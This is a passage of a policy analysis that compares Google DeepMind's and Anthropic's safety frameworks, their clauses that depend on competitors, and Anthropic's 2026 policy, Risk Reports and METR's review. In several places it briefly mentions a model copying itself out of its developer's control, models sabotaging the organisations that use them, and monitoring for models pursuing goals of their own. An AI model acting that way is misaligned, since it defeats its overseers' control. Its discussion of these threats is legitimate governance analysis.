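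Google's strictest recommendation is level 4 security, for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but it emphasizes that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt it. Google recommends this level because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time. The condition that the whole field adopt it is harder to justify if Google builds such a model first. No other company would have an equivalent for a while, and Google might use the model to extend its lead. A thief could not get an equivalent elsewhere, so Google would have little reason to wait for other companies before securing its own. The condition makes more sense if several companies reach this point together, or if Google arrives late.

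Google also relies on security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's control and, since version 3.1, to stop people from tampering with the weights. Poor security at another company reduces neither danger. Even with ordinary theft, some thieves may find Google easier to steal from than a rival, for example because they have bribed an employee at Google but have nobody at the rival.

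Google DeepMind also wrote that building the necessary security "will take time". This counts against making its own effort conditional, because a company that waits for its rivals before starting may not be ready when its model needs protection. The collective-action argument shows that six careful companies achieve far more than one, but it does not follow that one company should wait for the other five, particularly when a theft could be catastrophic and even three percentage points might be worth the money.

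### What the wording leaves out

| Part | General condition in version 2.0 | Specific rules in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether organizations across the field adopt similar protocols | Other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, or similar models have security no better than Google's |
| Proof required | None stated | Google's own assessment, with no standard of proof |
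| Who decides | None stated | An unnamed "governance function" approves external deployments |
| What may change | Google's adoption of any protocol in the framework | Safeguards on deployment and security of the weights |
| Floor | None stated | Remaining risk that Google considers acceptable |
| Disclosure | None stated | No duty to announce that Google relied on a rival's weakness |
| Way back | None stated | Google may update its safeguards after deployment, with no duty to restore them |

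The trigger in version 2.0 was too vague to test. Google could have cited other companies' frameworks as evidence that the field had adopted similar protocols, or cited the leading developers that had no framework as evidence that it had not.

The condition could be either a relaxing clause or a matching clause. "May depend" could mean that Google would follow the protocols until others fell short, or that it would start following them once others joined in. Google DeepMind wrote at the time that it had already built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, which suggests that it followed the framework by default, at least for testing. For the most costly security levels, which Google had only recommended, it is just as plausible that Google would wait for others.

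The rules in version 3.1 have more definite triggers, but the only minimum standard they set is that Google must find the remaining risk acceptable. For deployment, Google measures this by the "increase in likelihood of harm" from releasing the model. That increase gets smaller as other companies' safeguards get worse, so the least careful rival can lower Google's standard. OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. In one of Google's examples, the rival's safeguards are also less effective than Google's, but the rules don't require this, and for security Google only has to match the rival.

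Google does not promise to tell the public when it relies on any of these comparisons. It "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model has reached a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google concluded that its model added little risk because a rival's was already available, it could also conclude that it had nothing to report.

### A firmer commitment or the same discretion

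The later versions can be read as a firmer commitment by Google. It no longer warns that it might not adopt its own framework, and its tests for dangerous capabilities no longer depend on anyone else. Google DeepMind (2025) described version 3.0 as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and more kinds of deployment now need approval. Google also raised its security recommendation in version 3.1 without waiting for the rest of the field.

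The other reading is that Google kept its discretion but stopped drawing attention to it. Google deleted the statement that adoption may depend on rivals, but it has not promised to act regardless of what rivals do. It still reserves the right to change its approach over time.

The full documents mostly support the second reading, except that Google did state some of its discretion. It moved the condition from the introduction into the rules by which it approves models, where it covers less but is easier to use. Under version 2.0, Google would have had to claim that the field as a whole had failed to adopt similar protocols, whereas under version 3.1 it can point to a single comparable model with weaker safeguards, during an ordinary safety review that outsiders may never see. The framework's testing procedures became firmer, but its safeguards did not, at least with respect to rivals.

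These rules now matter in practice. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but temporarily withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported that trusted cyber defenders would get it first, while Google improved its guardrails with feedback from early testers.

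Google was clearly cautious here, but its caution fits both readings, since both allow the company to do more than its framework requires. The most obvious comparison also gave it little reason to weaken its safeguards, because OpenAI had released Astra four weeks earlier with strengthened protections against cyber misuse. A better test would be a rival that released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. thezvi considers the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". That is too sweeping for Google, which does commit to reviewing a dangerous model before release, but the complaint is fair in that Google has not committed to how much a rival's carelessness may count in that review.

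## Anthropic's exceptions to its pause promise, 2023 to 2025

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training or releasing models whenever the safeguards required for them were not ready. The same documents described when Anthropic might loosen those requirements. The 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a rogue state. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a clause that could apply if any competitor was careless. Anthropic is not known to have used either exception.

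### The promise

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training such a model, Anthropic needed security that terrorists and ordinary hackers were unlikely to defeat. Anthropic could deploy the model, even internally, only after leading experts had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe.

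Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It planned to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning early, leaving a sixfold buffer before the point of real danger. If the plan worked, Anthropic would train a model that just reached the warning level, then stop unless the safeguards were ready.

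Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had. It described the level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but added intermediate steps. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. For example, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers or move its weights to an isolated network. If such measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it expected to do this rarely. It would also pause training any equally capable model until level 3 security was in place.

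Anthropic dropped the promise about finances. It said instead that it would warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses were possible and run exercises to prepare for incidents, including a pause. The pause rules were the same in version 2.2, from May 2025, the last version before the 2026 rewrite.

### The emergency exception of 2023

The first exception appeared in a passage about policy updates. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, but "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. It gave the example of a rogue state or other clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. In this example, AI would also help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present the case for doing so publicly as far as possible.

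Under this exception, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because its models could help prevent the catastrophe. It did not make the marginal-risk argument that the models would add little danger of their own.

Anthropic rejected the argument from marginal risk in a footnote to the same document. It wrote that a model might move down from level 3 to level 2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count other companies' language models towards that change, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic would not consider it acceptable for its own to do so.

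### The competitor exception of 2024

Thirteen months later, Anthropic accepted a version of the argument it had rejected. In a footnote to the rules on policy changes, it wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

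If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level through regulation. Anthropic repeated the footnote word for word in version 2.2.

| Part | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help with the defence | Another frontier developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world |
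| Proof required | A "compelling case" | None stated |
| Who decides | Presumably the board, as for other updates, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; governments must also be consulted | Presumably the board, as for other changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What may change | Any of the policy's restrictions | The safeguards required at a threshold |
| Floor | None stated | None stated |
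| Disclosure | The case for loosening, as far as possible | The overall level of risk, including from Anthropic's own models |
| Other duties | None stated | Press the US government to regulate |
| Way back | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic would probably have had to amend its policy to use the 2024 exception, because the exception is attached to the rules on policy changes. The board would have had to approve the amendment, and Anthropic would have had to publish the new text before it took effect. Anthropic also consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, on policy changes. These are better checks than those on OpenAI's similar clause, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

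In other respects the footnote is weaker than OpenAI's clause, which came six months later. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic set no minimum level of safeguards and did not require itself to check the effect on overall risk. It assumed its own contribution to that risk would be small.

That assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose a rival is three months from finishing a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic already has one. The rival is "on track to imminently pass" the threshold, so the trigger is met. But nobody can use the rival's model yet, so for those three months any help attackers get because Anthropic lowered its safeguards adds to the risk.

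The assumption is also doubtful for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic expected to have to make a strong case about the risk that such a model would pursue goals its developers did not intend, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce that risk.

The duty to press for regulation comes closest to offering a way to end the exception, since a law binding every developer would remove the reason for it. But Anthropic did not say how much it would invest in pressing for regulation, and it would not have to restore its safeguards if that effort failed. Acknowledging the overall risk would probably be harder, because Anthropic would have to tell customers and investors that its own products were part of a serious danger.

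Version 2.0 also let Anthropic take rivals into account in a less visible way. To meet the level 3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools". The expert tests in version 1.0 did not include this comparison.

Anthropic did not say whether other companies' models counted as available tools. If they counted, its safeguards would become easier to approve as rivals released more dangerous models, and Anthropic would not need to invoke the footnote or meet its duties. The capability threshold for weapons was still fixed, because Anthropic measured it against the online resources available in 2023.

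### Emergencies and ordinary competition

The two exceptions would lead to different decisions in the same situation. Suppose a rival releases a poorly filtered chatbot that gives novices useful advice on biological weapons. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have no good reason to weaken its own filters, because weaker filters would not protect anyone from the rival's chatbot. Under the 2024 wording, it could weaken them, provided it judged the rival's conduct a serious risk to the world.

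Suppose a rogue state is about to lose control of a dangerous AI system. Anthropic could train a model to help governments contain it, but its new security measures will not be ready for six months. The 2023 exception would let Anthropic start training immediately. The justification would be that the model reduces the danger, and it would matter much less whether Anthropic adds only a little risk of its own.

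Such an emergency should also be rare and fairly short, whereas competition with less careful developers is normal in the industry. A single developer without a safety framework could set off the 2024 trigger by approaching a threshold, and the condition could then hold for years.

Commercial incentives make this worse. A company has few commercial reasons to declare that a rogue state is about to cause a catastrophe, but obvious ones to conclude that a competitor is careless, particularly when the company's own safeguards are late and the competitor is about to launch a product.

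The later wording still has some merit. The emergency exception didn't cover the more likely problem, that Anthropic would pause while ordinary companies with worse safeguards carried on. A company may simply break a promise that ignores this problem. By writing the footnote, Anthropic at least warned readers in advance and attached some duties to using it. It could have done the same with a stricter trigger and a minimum level of safeguards.

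### What readers understood

Readers had good reasons to think the promise was firm. Version 1.0 used the word "commit" for the pause and called its main requirements binding. Version 2.0's opening summary called the policy a public commitment, while the exception was in a footnote on the twelfth numbered page.

Some people who followed Anthropic's policy closely noticed the exceptions. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, criticized the policy's first version for saying too little about when Anthropic would alert the authorities, and mentioned the response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast as a "narrow case". By November 2024, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the old and new texts, had quoted the footnote about competitors.

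The dispute became heated after Anthropic dropped the pause promise in 2026. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, meaning that it had committed itself in advance. He said they had mentioned that the policy might change as Anthropic learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Another critic said that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

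Anthropic employees disputed parts of this. Critics had quoted earlier comments by one employee, who replied that he had only said the text was clear about when Anthropic would pause and had not ruled out changing it. Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led development of the 2026 policy, accepted that there was probably some truth in the complaints but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what. The evidence about private conversations comes mostly from memory, so it is hard to know how many employees made such statements or how carefully they phrased them.

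Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the policy "always" included a warning about rivals. This is accurate for version 2.0 but a considerable stretch for version 1.0, where the exception was for a global emergency and the footnote on rivals' models counts against the claim. Karnofsky does accept that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky's earlier writing is better evidence of intent. He wrote the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, including its sample escape clause, and has said he expected such policies to work mainly by building support for regulation, rather than through companies pausing alone. He evidently did not change his view of escape clauses to suit Anthropic in 2026, and the critic who recalled the conversations agreed that Karnofsky had been clear with him throughout.

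This shows what Karnofsky intended, but as thezvi points out, he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. METR was more closely involved with the original text, having advised Anthropic on version 1.0. A week after that version appeared, METR published its own sample clause on competitors. So people who helped design these policies were thinking about competitors from the start, yet Anthropic published a much narrower exception.

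Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the promise depended on competitors with whether Anthropic could revoke it. Until October 2024, the promise did not depend on whether ordinary competitors were careful, and readers who understood it that way were right. After that date it did, and any employee who said otherwise was going beyond the text. Every version allowed the board to change the policy, so the promise was never irrevocable. Critics reply that a company has not committed to a pause if it can rewrite the conditions whenever a pause becomes inconvenient. This is a strong objection to relying on the policy, but it applies equally to a version with no exceptions.

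### Whether Anthropic used either exception

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the entries up to May 2026 record no use of either exception. A proper use of the 2024 exception would be hard to miss, because Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly. The log also includes minor failures, such as an October 2024 report that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It would be odd for a company to disclose these and hide a formal decision to lower its safeguards because of a rival.

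Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, a developer pausing alone, had not yet arisen. This makes it less likely that Anthropic secretly used the exception, but does not fully rule it out, because the 2024 trigger could be met without anyone pausing.

Anthropic could reduce the pressure to pause more easily by changing its standards than by using the exception. Its level 3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders in general, meaning those who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision and did not attribute it to competitors, so none of the exception's duties applied.

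Anthropic could also avoid a pause by concluding that a model had not reached a threshold. GovAI reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to reach this conclusion, since crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. There is no evidence that Anthropic reached this conclusion to avoid a pause, but a close judgement about capabilities could have the same effect as an exception without requiring Anthropic to say anything publicly about its rivals.

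Two weeks later Anthropic removed the pause promise by rewriting the whole policy. It cited the problem of less careful competitors, but it used its general power to revise the policy rather than the footnote.

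## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its commitments related to competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions promised a pause whenever safeguards fell short, but this one makes narrower promises to delay. Anthropic must delay a very capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. If even one close competitor has weak safeguards, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait. But Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it accepts that AI is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead by citing its competitors' share of that risk.

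### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified how Anthropic would recognize a dramatic speed-up in AI research and stated that the company remains free to pause in cases the policy does not mention. Version 3.2, on 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The newest known version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 8 July. It was probably still current on 12 November, when Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was from August.

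Two new kinds of document have taken over much of the role of the pause promise. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress towards them.

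Anthropic reports meeting at least one of the Roadmap's goals. In February it set out to build an internal method that would match everyone in its bug bounty programs at finding ways around its weapons filters. Those programs pay outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this work on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching. A promise to pause differs because it matters most when the company cannot reach the required standard in time.

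### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic sets out its safeguards in a table with three columns. The first lists capability thresholds. The second lists Anthropic's plans for each threshold, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The third lists its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The plans and the recommendations differ widely in the row on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs.

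| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones, extended to the most likely routes to these weapons | Measures that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably |
| Theft of the model | Security at least as strong as now | Probably about level 4 on RAND's scale, depending on which attackers remain outside a credible system of rules |
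| Argument required | None specific to this threshold | A strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
| Work with governments | Identify the most worrying threats and send policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to them | None listed |

Anthropic designed its existing protections mainly against attackers with modest resources and expertise. They may also stop a better-funded team, but Anthropic does not promise this. If a model crossed this threshold and Anthropic found that a well-funded team could steal it, the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to find adequate interim measures or stop. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has to describe the remaining risk in a Risk Report but may keep offering the model unless one of its commitments related to competitors applies.

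The gap is smaller for less extreme dangers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the industry on weapons that already exist and on the risk that AI systems might sabotage the organizations using them, but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For models that automate research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, which could still leave the risk very high.

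### What counts as "highly capable"

Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help build a novel biological weapon, but could not transform AI research, would not count.

Either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic compares the new rate with what it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, and with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial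 part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. To match two such years, a developer would have to achieve a gain of about 81 times in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily be enough, because research can run into other limits.

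In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that doubling the speed of research with AI tools would not meet this definition's threshold if a shortage of computing power slowed research by the same amount, because progress might then continue without accelerating. The decision fits the purpose of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could depend heavily on AI to do its research without having a model that counts as highly capable.

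### Appendix A, scenario by scenario

Anthropic put its competitor-contingent clauses in Appendix A, under the title "Commitments Related to Competitors". It describes three scenarios.

| Part | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor's safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost |
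| Proof required | Clear evidence about competitors | Strong evidence about all of these competitors | Strong evidence about one competitor |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What Anthropic must do | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Make a significant effort to match or exceed the better safeguard |
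| Delay | Required until the argument is ready | Required until Anthropic has caught up | Not necessarily |
| Disclosure | None specific to this scenario | None specific to this scenario | None specific to this scenario |
| End of the duty | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic matches the competitors | None stated |

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy and so would probably decide whether a scenario applies. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement.

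The scenario in which Anthropic leads comes closest to the old promise, because it holds Anthropic to the full industry standard and requires it to delay development as well as release. But doubt about the lead can prevent the duty from starting and can also end it. The duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and competitors keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic may then resume as soon as it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it had delayed a model for two months, credible rumours that a competitor was catching up could be enough to change that belief, even if they didn't prove anything. Anthropic could have required clear evidence that it had lost the lead before the duty ended, just as it requires clear evidence of a lead before the duty begins. It also doesn't define "soon" or "significant".

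If the competitor catching up is careful, the duty based on strong safety measures may replace the one based on Anthropic's lead. This second duty is a matching clause, and its weakness is that it applies only if "all" competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures. Suppose there are four such competitors, and three have excellent security and monitoring. If the fourth has neither, Anthropic does not have to match the other three, even if its own safeguards are worse than theirs. The same is true if the fourth has good safeguards but keeps them so secret that no one has strong evidence of them.

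Two companies with this commitment could also wait for each other. If neither can yet show that it has contained the risk, the commitment doesn't oblige either to catch up, so one of them would have to show this first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" of its own safety, which would help, but it has not promised to reach the industry standard first.

General upleveling applies to models of any capability and needs only one better competitor, so it is probably the most common scenario. Suppose a competitor finds a filter that halves the number of successful attacks and adds 2 percent to its computing costs. If the filter would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to match the result. If Anthropic's systems work differently and the filter would add 8 percent, the duty doesn't apply, however much safer the filter would make them.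 The duty may help good ideas spread, but Anthropic would have commercial reasons to adopt many cheap improvements without it.

### A close competitor with weak safeguards

Suppose Anthropic has finished a highly capable model and needs six months to secure it against theft by a foreign state. If its nearest competitor is clearly three years behind, Anthropic has to take the six months. If its only close competitor is two months behind and has already secured its own model to a high standard, Anthropic has to wait until it has caught up with that competitor on safety.

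If a competitor is two months behind and has poor security, Appendix A requires no delay, because Anthropic's lead is too small to matter, the competitor's safety measures aren't strong, and there is no better safeguard to copy. The result is the same if the competitor's security is unknown or if a second, careful competitor is equally close.

This gap is deliberate. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because a careful developer might otherwise pause alone while careless ones continued. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause in this situation unless its board changed the policy. Now it can continue without changing the policy, so the 2024 exception has in effect become the default.

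Anthropic still has to carry out its own plans. For models that automate research, these include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic checks on whether its models pursue goals of their own. These measures could reduce the danger considerably, but Anthropic does not have to prove that they make it acceptably low before continuing.

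On 2 April, Anthropic added a clarification to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the scenarios do not cover. It said this had already been true of version 3.0. A company can pause whether or not its policy mentions it, so the sentence creates no new duty. But it corrects the impression that Anthropic would pause only when Appendix A required it, and employees can cite it if they think the company should stop.

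Anthropic later used some of this freedom. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### Going ahead because competitors are dangerous too

Anthropic has a separate procedure for decisions that rest on marginal risk. It applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers' models. In that case, its Risk Report must cover four subjects:

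- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits of keeping its models or building better ones, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including through talks with policymakers and other developers.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon, and a competitor has published the weights of a similar model. Anthropic would first have to state how much risk its own model poses after safeguards, without subtracting the risk from the published model. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists. It would then compare the two models. If the published model did only half as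 well in tests, or needed expensive hardware, many attackers would prefer Anthropic's, and the argument that Anthropic's model adds little risk would be weak.

Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from published weights is largely unavoidable because nobody can recall them, but a competitor could quickly improve poor filters on a closed service, or a regulator could force it to. Anthropic could use this distinction between avoidable and unavoidable risks to limit the argument to dangers that nobody can reverse, but the policy doesn't explain how to apply it.

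The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto, whereas it is only consulted on changes to the policy. This is the strongest check on a marginal-risk argument in any of the three companies' frameworks, since Anthropic's earlier exception required no approval from outside the board and OpenAI's clause lets its chief executive decide.

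The check has some weak points. Anthropic does not define "high" risk or a "major" role, and its executives would presumably make both judgements first. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, they need neither the comparison nor the additional approvals. The board could also remove the Trust's veto by amending the policy, which only requires consulting the Trust. But under the ownership structure that Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes, the Trust would elect most of the board. That makes such an amendment less likely, but it also means the two approvals would not be fully independent.

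Timing could be a larger problem. The board and the Trust approve a Risk Report, but Anthropic does not publish one with every model. When it publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. On a literal reading, though, only the full report needs the two approvals. Anthropic could therefore release a model and explain a few months later that its decision had depended on competitors. Requiring both approvals before the release would close this gap.

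Anthropic would publish the report with some passages removed. It must disclose each removal and aims to give a brief reason. It must also share the full report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version hid an important weakness. Until July, it had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is sensitive and the company has grown.

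### The Risk Reports and METR's review

Anthropic is not known to have used the marginal-risk procedure. It published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and the conclusions of the August report gave it little reason to rely on marginal risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misaligned models, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low, and that Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. These claims are about Anthropic's own models and safeguards, so if they are right, the absolute risk is low whatever competitors do.

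METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the report, on the danger that AI will automate AI research. It agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose any such removal. The review is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not need a marginal-risk argument for this danger in July, but it does not settle the question for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

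METR was less comfortable with Anthropic's view of the threshold and thought it plausible that the models had crossed it by 15 July. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

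The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In its broader investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, concluded from the team's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes her statement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds it unsurprising.

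The threshold determines whether a model counts as highly capable, and so whether Anthropic might have to delay it or get an outside review. Anthropic must get a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk, although the Trust can request one at any time. In August, Anthropic had not designated any model as highly capable, so this rule did not require METR's review. The rule makes outside review compulsory only after Anthropic has decided that a model has reached the threshold, although review is most useful while a company is making that decision.

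Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had removed a lot from METR's findings and that this made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals mean that only Anthropic and its reviewers can see the most important evidence for the public conclusion.

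### After Anthropic declared the threshold met

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

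These statements are compatible, because Anthropic can reach the threshold by expecting faster progress, but they leave unclear how Appendix A applies. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, whereas an expected acceleration concerns the whole company. The most natural reading is probably that Anthropic will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, which satisfies the first half of the scenario in which it leads.

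The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is well over a year away, but OpenAI could cross Anthropic's threshold earlier, because a large enough speed-up would count even if humans still led the research. Anthropic would find it hard to show clearly that OpenAI and every other competitor are far behind, or to show that all of them have contained the risk. So neither duty to delay seems to apply, unless Anthropic knows much more about its competitors than the public does.

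Anthropic's alleged pitch to investors could complicate this conclusion. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute alleged in November that Anthropic was telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage. An advantage is less than the clear lead that Appendix A requires, but a company that advertises an advantage to investors should at least explain why it is too small to trigger the duty.

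Techkoll, a Swedish news site, also relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading. The Techkoll article, which AI wrote using only the headline and opening lines of the Financial Times report, does not identify which part. It may be the threshold, or the plans and reviews that follow from it. The article is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had invoked Appendix A. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, which would be the natural place to explain which scenario, if any, applies.

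### The dispute over dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post accompanying version 3.0 and credited the old policy with some successes. It said the policy had led it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that it had put all the level 3 safeguards into practice in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also said that other developers had adopted similar frameworks and that the same ideas had helped shape early laws.

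Anthropic then gave three reasons for a change: thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for future models. None of these reasons directly implies that Anthropic should drop its promise to pause.

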